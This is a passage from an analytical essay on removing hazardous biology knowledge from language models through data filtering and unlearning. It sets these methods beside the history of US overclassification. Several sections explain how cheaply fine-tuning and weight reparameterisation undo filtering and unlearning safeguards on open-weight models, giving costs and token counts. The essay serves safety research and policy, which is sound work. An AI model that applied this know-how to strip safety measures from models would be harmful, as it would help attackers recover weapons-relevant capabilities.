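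EleutherAI thinks finding the right text would be a greater obstacle than computing power, and notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because it includes the test questions and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. Text with real weapons value might be much harder to collect, though. Nobody has established how the effort needed to collect such text relates to how well a model learns from it.

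Besides filtering, the group tried training models on deliberately false biology. It had a model rewrite the proxy papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the final training stage. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. Even wrong biology may have taught the models the subject's vocabulary and so helped them guess.

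### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filter affects only what is in the weights. EleutherAI tested how filtered models perform when the missing text is supplied with the question. It took 1,000 abstracts from the proxy papers and had another model write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

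This is a serious limitation for models that can search the web. The paper argues that a user who can find the text with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model might add little. That argument works for a simple fact. It works less well for a paper that an amateur can find but not understand, because a filtered model that reads well can still explain it.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail on these questions even when it was given the abstract. The two methods therefore complement each other, at least until someone retrains the model. None of the defences worked when the group combined retraining with supplied text.

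### How unlearning works and how researchers test it

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, describe Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) as the unlearning method that researchers most often use for comparison in tests of tamper resistance. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns the tokens into long lists of numbers, called representations, which the next layer uses. RMU picks a layer and trains the model to give useless representations for hazardous text and unchanged ones for everything else. In its usual form it minimises

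*L* = mean ‖*h*(*x*) − *c·u*‖² + *α* · mean ‖*h*(*y*) − *h*₀(*y*)‖²

Here *x* is text from the forget domain, *y* is harmless text, *h* is the representation in the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the representation in the original model. The first term pulls the representation of hazardous text towards a random direction *u*, with a strength set by *c*. The second term keeps the representation of harmless text close to the original, and *α* balances the two terms. Later layers receive noise when the subject is hazardous, so the model's answers are useless. But the formula does not require the facts to be removed from the rest of the weights.

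The simplest test of unlearning is to retrain the model on the text it was supposed to forget. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports such a test on a Llama 2 model, using a standard set of questions about fictional authors. After each of three common unlearning methods, the model quickly relearned the answers. With the paper's own method, it took longer to relearn them, but not as long as a model that had never trained on the material.

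This test cannot show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned the material again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that can, called *Retraining on T*. Suppose researchers make a model forget 100 unrelated facts, then retrain it on 50 of them. If it can then answer questions about the other 50, that knowledge must have remained in the weights, because the retraining text did not contain it. According to the same paper, unlearned models regain knowledge surprisingly easily, sometimes after fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks, and researchers still don't understand the reasons well.

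Newer methods try to prepare for this by simulating later fine-tuning during unlearning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026) examines whether unlearned knowledge can stay removed through further fine-tuning while the model still learns new tasks. Open-weight models need both, because people download them largely to adapt them, and a model that resisted all retraining would be of little use.

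Glarou and Jaggi's results show that a model's apparent ignorance can be misleading. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. In a model of about a billion parameters, filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 compared with no filtering. Applying the unlearning method RMU to the filtered model raised it by 4.69. Although this model seemed far more ignorant, it needed to be trained on only about one and a half times as much medical text as the filtered model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one.

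### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, combines filtering with unlearning from the start of pretraining. They first removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus by tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on the most clearly medical part of the removed text, making the model worse at predicting it. Ordinary training on the remaining text repaired much of the collateral damage along the way.

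They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until it could predict new ones as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. At about a billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering alone, 0.23 million after token-level filtering, and 2.09 million with suppression, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. The ratio of tokens needed with suppression to tokens needed with document filtering grew with model size, from about three in the smallest model (113 million parameters) to thirteen in the second largest.

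The amounts are tiny, even though the multiple is large. Two million tokens is roughly the length of fifteen or twenty novels, and 0.010% of what the model processed in pretraining. Every model reached the target. On medical questions, as opposed to the text of papers, DETER's lead over token-level filtering had disappeared by the end of the retraining. DETER also makes the filter's mistakes more damaging, because it may train the model against a harmless document that a text classifier wrongly flags, while filtering normally just leaves the document out of training.

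Other methods, such as selective gradient masking and modular models, try to confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that developers can remove.

### Protein models and 80 dollars of computing

Maiwald and colleagues, many of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models in October 2026. These models learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, which also lets them predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The group trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

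The filter worked well at removing one ability while keeping related ones. It had a greater effect on larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the model trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

The removal was not durable, because fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case was restoring the largest model's ability to fill in viral sequences, which took 12 to 20 hours on one processor of a common type. The group prices this at $47 to $79. Performance on other proteins fell slightly. Recovery cost more for larger models, so the price might become a real obstacle for very large ones, but the group could not test models above 3 billion parameters.

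The filtered model regained part of the ability without seeing the removed data. When the group fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed ahead. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that a very simple program reading a filtered model's internal representations could sometimes detect signals relevant to misuse. The model had therefore learned something about the excluded subject from data that the filter allowed.

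Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100, given a suitable dataset. They base this on one of EleutherAI's retraining runs, which cost about $50. But the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered one when those runs ended, so the $50 did not cover full recovery. The cost of full recovery is unknown, though it is unlikely to be large for models of that size.

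### A proof that complete filtering is no guarantee

All these experiments used imperfect filters. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even a perfect filter, one that let through no hazardous documents, would not guarantee slow recovery.

What a model retains can be measured by mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another. After complete filtering, the mutual information between the weights and the removed documents is zero, but the model can still be arranged so that it learns a removed fact at once. The proof includes a model with a single weight, *a*, which receives a number *X*, either −1 or +1, and outputs *aX*. The forbidden fact is that the correct answer is *X* itself. The developer releases the model with *a* = 0, so it always outputs zero and reveals nothing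 about the fact. Its error on any example is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct. Complete unlearning, in the strict sense that a model's representations reveal nothing about the right answers, has the same weakness.

A language model is vastly more complicated than this example, but a similar effect is plausible. A model trained on much ordinary biology already has most of the concepts in a hazardous paper, and may need to learn only how they fit together.

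The proof also relies on the fact that different sets of weights can produce identical outputs but learn at different speeds. Any guarantee would have to hold for the set that learns fastest, since an attacker might be able to convert the model's weights to that set with little effort. Rosati and colleagues tested such a conversion on EleutherAI's own models with a short retraining run. As released, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the retraining examples and the unfiltered one 68.9%. After a conversion that left its outputs unchanged, the filtered model reached 69.3%. They conclude that the resistance EleutherAI measured was an artefact of how the weights were written.

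The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the proof. On examples held back from the retraining, which are a better test of knowledge, the converted model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so conversion narrowed the original gap of about 15 points to 6. Each model had only three runs, all far shorter than EleutherAI's. Still, the results show that an attacker can remove much of the early advantage of filtering with little compute. Rosati and colleagues' proof rules out a guarantee based only on what was removed, but they accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack.

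### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Knowledge removed | Largest model | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | About 300 million tokens | Still below the unfiltered model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Nearly full recovery for under $80 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |
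| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |

Filtered models in the table needed between 0.10 million and more than 300 million tokens to recover, but much of this spread probably comes from how each group defined recovery. EleutherAI counted correct answers to exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, a score that may improve as soon as the model picks up the papers' style and vocabulary. A model is unlikely to regain the facts of medicine from 0.10 million tokens, about the length of one short novel.

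The domains also differ in how much a model can learn about the missing part from the remaining data. In most cases, removing one family of viruses barely affected a protein model's performance on other families, and the model likewise could not learn much about the missing family from the rest. Medical knowledge overlaps more with general biology, as does much of the knowledge that matters for weapons.

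In practice, whether filtering lasts probably depends most on access to the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding sequences out of their estimate, reasonably, since nearly all of them are in public databases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that where the data is public and the model's weights are open, filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. It also warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biological models, which lowers both the skill and the cost required. Filtering should last longer where the missing text is rare, scattered or unpublished.

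*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found, as Maiwald and colleagues did, that filtering takes more away from larger models, but the evidence on how model size affects recovery is mixed. In the protein models, larger models needed a greater share of the original training to restore performance, contrary to the earlier result for language models. In Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, the share fell because the number of tokens needed hardly changed while pretraining grew about ninefold. None of the groups tested a model close in size to a leading commercial one.

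The amount of retraining tested also matters, because an experiment can only show resistance up to the point where the researchers stop. EleutherAI's filtered models withstood at least 10,000 steps of one kind of retraining, but other kinds might work faster.

### Disclosure that nobody can reverse

The protein filter would offer almost no protection against a capable adversary by the Smyth Report's standard of a year's work for 15 scientists, because such an adversary could get around it with a day of computing. It may still stop someone without machine learning training or help from a coding agent, and it is cheap for the developer.

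A government cannot make people forget what a newspaper has printed, as the US government found in the *Progressive* case. Similarly, open-weight models cannot be recalled once released, according to the University of Oxford announcement. If a developer discovers a month after release that its filter missed a category of documents, it can train a better model, but every existing copy of the old one will still work. A company that keeps its weights private can replace the model its customers use and watch for misuse in the meantime.

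Unlearning before an open release resembles the mistake agencies sometimes make when they redact an electronic document by drawing black boxes over secret passages but leaving the text underneath. Anyone can then recover the text by copying the page into another program. Filtering is closer to never writing the passage, though a reader with the right sources can still add it.

Restoring a model is also like a leak in that it only has to happen once. Only the first person would have to pay the $80 from the protein experiment. If that person posts the restored weights, everyone else can download them without needing the data or skill that the retraining required.

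## Withholding too much: overclassification and overfiltering

A filter can miss hazardous text, or it can overfilter, removing harmless text along with the hazardous. Governments have long made a similar mistake, overclassification, in which officials classify information that does not meet the official standard, or classify it at too high a level or for too long.

Executive Order 13526 does not define overclassification. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) covers reviews at 13 agencies. Its working definition of overclassification is marking information as classified when it fails at least one of the order's tests, such as the requirement that someone can describe the damage from disclosure. Read literally, this definition does not cover a document marked Top Secret that should have been marked Secret.

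### The 2006 audit

In December 2005 Matthew Aid, a historian of intelligence, wrote to the National Archives with concerns about records missing from its open shelves. The Information Security Oversight Office investigated, and its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (April 2006) identifies ten efforts to re-examine records that the public could already read. Together these efforts removed at least 25,315 records from public access. The reviewing agency believed that its secrets had been released without permission in about 40 percent of cases, and wanted a different agency to check the record in the rest.

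The auditors reviewed 1,353 of the withdrawn records again. They called a withdrawal appropriate if some of the record's information clearly met the standard for continued classification. They called it inappropriate if none of the information did, or if the agency had reclassified the record without following the proper procedure. They called it questionable if the agency's guide was too vague or the case needed more research. They found 64 percent of the withdrawals appropriate, 24 percent inappropriate and 12 percent questionable, but the results varied widely between the five efforts they sampled.

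| Who re-examined the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, in State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after finding a researcher's collection online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

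In the State Department files, CIA reviewers withdrew many records over innocuous mentions of the agency, and many others only because they contained the word "intelligence", as a crude word-list filter would. Even among the withdrawals that the auditors accepted, a significant number were made because a CIA official was listed as having received a copy of an otherwise unclassified document. The agency also withdrew records it knew were unclassified, to disguise which records held the secrets it cared about.

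The figure of 24 percent includes all 134 of FEMA's records, which failed only because the rules at the time did not allow the agency to reclassify them. Some of those records may well have contained secrets. Without FEMA's records, the inappropriate share falls to about 15 percent. The sample also overrepresents the smaller efforts, since the Air Force made 70 percent of all the withdrawals but supplied only 30 percent of the sample. If each effort in the table counts in proportion to its size, about 12 percent of the withdrawals were inappropriate, 17 percent questionable and 71 percent appropriate.

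The test was also lenient, because a single secret anywhere in a record justified withdrawing the whole record. The auditors accepted nearly every Kennedy Library withdrawal they sampled. But the agencies concerned reviewed 405 documents that library staff had flagged in their first search and judged 319 to be unclassified or fit for release in full.

J. William Leonard, who ran the Information Security Oversight Office, wrote in its *ISOO Director's Message* that even trained officials with the latest guides were clearly right only 64 percent of the time. The sample is weak evidence for this claim about officials in general, because it consists mostly of decades-old records that agencies had already singled out. It does show both kinds of error in the same set of records. Most of the sampled records held real secrets that earlier reviewers had released by mistake, and the attempt to recover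 them also caught harmless records.

### Later reviews and their critics

In the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, Congress told inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal agencies, to look for overclassification. Between 2013 and 2016, 13 of their offices reviewed 3,797 classified documents. The Defense Department's inspector general judged 23 of 220 documents, about 10 percent, to be misclassified or overclassified. The State Department's inspector general found one of 34, and the Agency for International Development's found none of 21. A follow-up at the Department of Transportation found rates of about 7.5 percent in one component and 3.5 percent in another.

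Clerical errors were far more common. Seventy percent of the Defense documents had some discrepancy, and officials at the development agency had marked only five of their 21 documents correctly. At the Justice Department, auditors counted 357 marking errors in 141 documents, according to Courthouse News.

Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told the same outlet that the Justice auditors had used too narrow a definition. He argued that the root of the problem was "mistakes in judgment about what to classify". An official can mark a legal opinion on surveillance correctly and still be wrong to keep it from the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* makes the same complaint about the Defense review, which dealt mainly with how officials classify and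 much less with what they classify and why. It concedes that the procedural approach is easier to quantify. Tests of training-data filters have a similar limitation. Comparing a text classifier's decisions with labels based on the filter specification can show that the classifier follows the specification, but not that the specification filters out the right material.

The newest official figures also mostly concern procedure. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that inspectors visited five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of 161 classified documents. The most common fault was a missing list of sources. Eight of the nine classification guides they examined were deficient. The report gives no separate rate for overclassification, a gap that Aftergood's *ISOO Reports Nine Percent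 Drop* (2006) had noted in the office's annual report almost two decades earlier.

The office has had trouble collecting even simpler data. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office could not tell whether the agencies' spending had changed or only their accounting. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Audit of NARA's Information Security Oversight Office* (2024) found that the office had stopped visiting agencies during the audit period, January 2021 to June 2023, and had no fully documented method for monitoring them. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists overclassification as a focus of the board's work but also gives no rate for it.

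Another possible measure of overclassification is how often employees succeed when they formally challenge a marking. *Testimony of Scott Amey about Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy* reports that agencies decided 814 challenges in fiscal 2015 and overturned the marking, at least in part, in 411 of them. Two years later, only 8 percent of challenges succeeded, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). Neither figure is an overclassification rate, because employees challenge markings they already suspect. The large drop suggests that the success rate depends heavily on which documents they dispute.

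Officials' estimates of overclassification are much higher than any rate the auditors found. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read for it should not have been secret. Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that the share was perhaps half. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, thought that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. None of them had drawn a sample, but they had all read many secret documents, and they were probably answering a broader question than the inspectors were. A document can pass an audit because it matches an entry in a classification guide, even if that entry no longer protects anything. The audited rates of up to about 10 percent are therefore better evidence of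 how often officials break the rules than of how much secrecy is unnecessary.

### Why officials withhold too much

The best-documented cause of overclassification is a difference in penalties. An official who discloses a secret can lose their clearance or job, or go to prison. The executive order also provides sanctions for classifying improperly, and the 2010 Act allows cash awards for classifying accurately, but none of the 13 inspectors general found an agency that had used either.

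Officials multiply classification mistakes when they copy markings or practices from others. In fiscal 2016 agencies reported 39,240 original classification decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones (Price 2017, *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*). That is about 1,400 decisions to carry forward an existing marking for each new decision that something is secret. The one overclassified document in the State Department sample was a reply to a classified telegram. Its author had copied the telegram's markings, although nothing in the reply was classified, and had not taken the mandatory training. An FBI official who had wrongly classified material about a terrorist watch list told Justice Department auditors that he was following another intelligence agency's practice.

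Officials are also more cautious with secrets they do not understand. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office found that agencies were more likely to wrongly withdraw a record when they thought the secret in it belonged to another agency. Officials often have no guide to the other agency's secrets, so withholding the record is the safe choice.

Some classification hides things that would embarrass the government. The executive order forbids this, but Erwin Griswold, who had argued for the government against publication of the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that officials who classified information were mainly concerned with embarrassment, not national security. Audits are a poor test of that claim, because an official who hides a blunder is unlikely to record the reason. The CIA's removal of unclassified records is clearer evidence of deliberate misuse, although the agency removed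 them to protect other secrets.

Congress set up the Moynihan Commission, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, to study government secrecy. Its 1997 report treated secrecy as a form of regulation that governs what citizens may know rather than what they may do, under rules they cannot see. Moynihan added that agencies treat secrets as assets to keep or trade with other agencies. On this view, officials may have something to gain from withholding information besides avoiding blame.

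### What the excess costs

The harm from withholding information is hard to measure because the people who would have used it rarely learn that it was withheld. The 9/11 Commission concluded that overclassification interfered with sharing information between agencies and raised the cost of protecting it. Overclassification can also weaken protection of the secrets that matter. As Justice Potter Stewart wrote in the Pentagon Papers case, "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because people come to disregard the system.

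The economist Daniel Gross estimated one part of the cost in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders, which stopped inventors from disclosing their inventions or filing for patents abroad. The office lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross compared inventions and fields that the orders covered with others, and found that secrecy hindered commercial use of the inventions and slowed later work building on them. Affected companies moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view.

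Gross's result is a warning for filtering mainly because the harm from secrecy lasted long after the policy ended. The direct comparison is looser, because a secrecy order closed a patent to everyone, while people can still read a paper that a filter removes from training data. The harm from overfiltering would be closer to what Gross found if scientists came to rely on models to find and connect earlier work.

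Mark Harrison, a historian of the Soviet economy, describes an extreme case in *Secret Leviathan* (2023) and related articles. In the late 1940s the Soviet government tightened its secrecy laws, and officials who ran the labour camps became afraid to reveal where the camps were. But a camp could not easily order supplies or deal with a bank without giving its address. Officials spent years trying to solve this problem and never fully did. Harrison argues that secrecy kept the regime secure but made it less able to govern. The case shows what happens when nearly all the blame falls on disclosure. Because Soviet penalties were far harsher than American ones, it is a poor guide to the harm classification ordinarily does.

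### When removing a document is worthwhile

The trade-off in all these cases has a simple form. Let *p* be the probability that a document is hazardous, *H* the harm from keeping a hazardous document, and *B* the benefit lost by removing a harmless one. On average, keeping the document costs *pH* and removing it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Removal is therefore better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

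If *H* equals *B*, the developer should remove only documents that are more likely hazardous than not. If *H* is 99 times *B*, the developer should remove any document with more than a 1 percent chance of being hazardous. Removing many harmless documents can therefore be the right policy if the hazardous ones are dangerous enough.

Suppose the person deciding will be blamed for *H* but loses nothing when *B* is lost. For that person *B* is zero, so the threshold is zero, and the best choice is to remove every document with any chance of being hazardous. The executive order's rule against classifying in cases of significant doubt implies a fairly high threshold, but the penalties officials face push even honest and competent ones towards a threshold of zero.

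The formula assigns no benefit to a hazardous document, although a virology paper may have plenty. It also evaluates each document separately, although a document's value depends on what else the model is trained on. Removing one of a hundred explanations of how vaccines work loses almost no benefit, but removing all hundred loses far more than a hundred times as much. The harm from a document may also depend on the others, if a model needs many examples to learn something dangerous.

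### Why a rare target produces many false alarms

Because hazardous documents are a tiny part of a web archive, even an accurate text classifier removes mostly harmless text. Suppose 0.1 percent of a corpus of 100 million documents is hazardous, and the classifier catches 95 percent of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would remove 95,000 hazardous documents and 999,000 harmless ones.

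| | In the corpus | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 99,900,000 | 999,000 | 98,901,000 |

Only about 9 percent of the removed documents are hazardous. By the formula above, removing the whole flagged group is worthwhile only if *H* is more than about 10.5 times *B*. That may well be true for weapons information, so these numbers are not a reason to reject filtering altogether.

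A test score can mislead. On a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, this text classifier would have an F1 score of 0.97. On the corpus, where hazardous documents are much rarer, the same error rates would give an F1 score of 0.16. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would keep about 900,000 more harmless documents, whereas raising the catch rate from 95 to 100 percent would remove only another 5,000 hazardous ones.

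A loss of 999,000 documents is only 1 percent of the harmless text, but most of those documents will be on subjects close to the hazardous one, because a text classifier rarely confuses a recipe with a weapons manual. If the corpus contained three million harmless documents on biology and chemistry, and all the false alarms fell among them, the filter would remove a third of them. In practice, EleutherAI's blocklist removed more than 8 percent of a web corpus.

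### What Anthropic's filter cost

In experiments at Anthropic in 2025, Chen and colleagues varied the filtering threshold and measured how much hazardous and useful knowledge the model lost. For each comparison, they trained one model on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP questions, and useful knowledge with general questions, mathematics, computer code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology.

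At the preferred threshold, the score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which removed a third of the margin over guessing. Scores did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests. With more aggressive filtering, the main loss was in chemistry and biology, as expected if false alarms come from neighbouring subjects. Staff who read samples of the flagged documents found that they matched the information the filter was meant to catch. The filter may therefore have raised far fewer false alarms at the preferred threshold than the example above assumes.

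Anthropic's preferred threshold was 0.939 on a scale from 0 to 1. If such a score were a true probability, the formula would imply that losing a harmless document is about 15 times as bad as keeping a hazardous one, which nobody at Anthropic is likely to believe. EleutherAI's threshold of 0.0105 would imply that keeping a hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. The difference probably has little to do with the two groups' values, because a text classifier's score depends on its training examples, which usually contain a much larger share of hazardous text than the web does. Developers therefore have to find the threshold by training models and testing them, as Anthropic did.

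The group also added a second check, using the large prompted model that had scored best on its synthetic test documents. The combined filter did worse than the small text classifier alone, and performance on hazardous questions rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

The finding of no significant loss has two limits. First, the group drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. This isolates the effect of the filter but doesn't measure the harm from having less text, which matters to a developer that has already used all the good text it can find. Second, the tests of harmless knowledge are broad. A model could lose most of what it knew about treating nerve agent poisoning without a visible change in its score on general chemistry and biology.

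### Removing tokens instead of documents

A finer filter can spare more of the harmless text. Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* in early 2026. Medicine was their forget domain, and they tried to preserve biology and everything else. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and compared three filters:

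- Document filtering drops a whole document if a text classifier calls it medical.
- Loss masking leaves medical tokens in place, but the model gets no training in predicting them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word.

The text classifier for the last two uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term. Its training examples mark whole phrases, so it can flag all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

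Rathi and Radford compared the filters by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. Matching their largest model trained with token removal would take less than 1/7,000 of that model's compute, which they call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. The 7,000-fold figure probably involves extrapolation, since the compute used for their models spans about two orders of magnitude and 7,000 is nearly four. It also doesn't measure how much work an attacker would have to do, since Glarou and Jaggi needed very little retraining to undo a token filter.

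The other results were consistent with this. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On free-response consumer health questions, the token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, while document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not affect other subjects. In a separate test with 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford varied the threshold to remove between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently preserved more biology ability than document filtering. Stricter thresholds gave a better trade-off in larger models but lowered performance in all areas.

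Document filtering also had a drawback that appeared only when the two researchers later trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered the ordinary ones.

Token filtering is even more precise than the paragraph markings on a classified report, since it can remove a single phrase from a sentence. If a history of Syria contains a medical aside, the filter can remove the aside and the model can still learn from the rest of the history.

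Marking or filtering smaller units reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The Transportation Department's inspector general noted that a paragraph combining several sources takes the level of the most secret one. A later author may then copy a harmless sentence from that paragraph and give it the same level. A token filter has a similar difficulty with a phrase that combines medical and ordinary words. Finer marking also requires more decisions, and the inspectors' reports describe many documents whose authors had not marked the paragraphs properly. A program can handle the extra decisions, but people still have to supply or check the examples it learns from, and labellers disagree with one another.

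### Which causes apply to developers

A commercial developer has a reason to care about *B* that a classifying official lacks, because customers may leave if its model is less useful. But it bears only part of the loss. If a filter makes a model worse at tropical medicine, the developer loses a few subscriptions, while patients and students bear the rest. It bears only part of *H* as well, since most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. If the developer bears a fraction *b* of the lost benefit and a fraction *h* of the harm, it will remove documents when

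*p* > *bB*/(*bB* + *hH*).

The developer removes too little when *b* is larger than *h*, and too much when *h* is larger. Competition for customers raises *b*, while legal liability and fear of scandal raise *h*. The American record therefore gives no general reason to expect companies to overfilter, and a company under strong commercial pressure may well filter too little.

The balance can differ inside the company. Staff responsible for safety may be blamed for a dangerous model but not for a slightly worse one, which would put them in the same position as the official. Anthropic's practice of plotting hazardous abilities against useful ones partly remedies this by showing the people who choose the threshold what they are giving up, but only for the abilities that were tested.

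Developers can copy earlier decisions much as government officials do. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o for its open-weight models, and a developer can carry a word list or a set of labels from one model to the next without rechecking each entry. Reuse saves work and is usually sensible, but an early mistake then affects every model that reuses the filter. Like officials handling unfamiliar secrets, a developer's staff may also know little about which pathogen research is dangerous and may remove a whole topic to be safe.

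Concealing embarrassment seems a weaker motive for removing weapons text, because little of that text reflects badly on an AI company. The motive could matter more if developers began filtering other subjects. Chen and colleagues suggest, for safety reasons, that developers could also filter out research papers on how AI systems might deceive people or sabotage their work. Such papers include much of the published criticism of AI companies' products. There is no evidence that a developer has used a filter to hide them.

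Customers are unlikely to press developers to fix overfiltering they don't notice. When the National Archives withdrew a record, it left a notice in the box, so researchers could see that something was missing. A model's user sees only a weak answer and cannot tell whether a filter removed the relevant text, the text never existed, or the model is poor at the subject. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to protect widely used abilities such as coding much better than specialist knowledge of toxicology or virology, where filters are most likely to remove harmless text by mistake.

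## Inconsistent labels and what they do to a filter

Developers count a filter's mistakes by comparing its decisions with labels that people or a stronger model have given to the same documents. The filter's text classifier usually learns from labels of the same kind, so if the labels are wrong, it learns the mistakes and then scores well for repeating them. Similarly, when government auditors judged 64 percent of the withdrawals from the National Archives appropriate, the figure depended on their own reading of each record, and other competent readers might have reached a different figure.

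### Errors, disagreements and vague categories

Similar documents can get different labels for several reasons. Someone may make an error, as when a guide lists an aircraft's range as Secret and a tired engineer marks it unclassified. Competent people who know the rule and the facts may still disagree, as two virologists might about whether a paper would help an attacker. A category can also be too vague to settle the question, as with Quist's example of "significant advances" in a technology. Two officials can apply those words with equal care and reach opposite answers.

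Machine learning researchers use the term "label noise" for several problems that look much alike in a set of labelled documents but need different remedies. Checking the work corrects errors, and asking more people helps to settle disagreements. If a category is vague, it needs a better definition, because extra labellers have no right answer to converge on.

### What auditors questioned at the Pentagon

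The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its 2006 report *Managing Sensitive Information* examined 111 recently classified documents from five offices that work directly for the Secretary of Defense. GAO questioned the classification decisions in 29 of them (26 percent), most often because it doubted that all the marked information met the official criteria. In ten instances, a single document seemed to treat similar information inconsistently, so differences between offices cannot explain the inconsistency.

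The auditors invited the offices to respond, and three offices did, addressing 17 of the 29 documents. For 13 of those 17, the auditors had questioned whether all the information marked Confidential or Secret needed to be classified. The offices conceded that the information in five documents was unclassified and that a sixth document should be downgraded from Secret to Confidential. They gave no opinion on three and apparently still disagreed with the auditors about the other four, so even a formal exchange between informed people did not settle every label.

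Clerical errors were much more common. The auditors found at least one marking error in 93 of the 111 documents, and 42 percent of the documents did not properly identify their sources. A later official cannot check a derivative marking without knowing its source.

GAO did not draw a random sample, since nobody knew how many classified documents the department held, so these percentages describe only the documents examined. The review also found a likely cause of inconsistency well beyond those documents. Seventeen military organisations estimated that they had a total of more than 2,200 classification guides, but the department's central library held only about 1,400, and its staff could not tell which were missing. Two careful officials could mark the same fact differently because one had an outdated guide. Agencies also counted their decisions inconsistently. The National Security Agency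 reported 12.5 million decisions in fiscal 2002 and only seven decisions the next year, because it had stopped counting e-mails.

### Nuclear secrets on the open shelves

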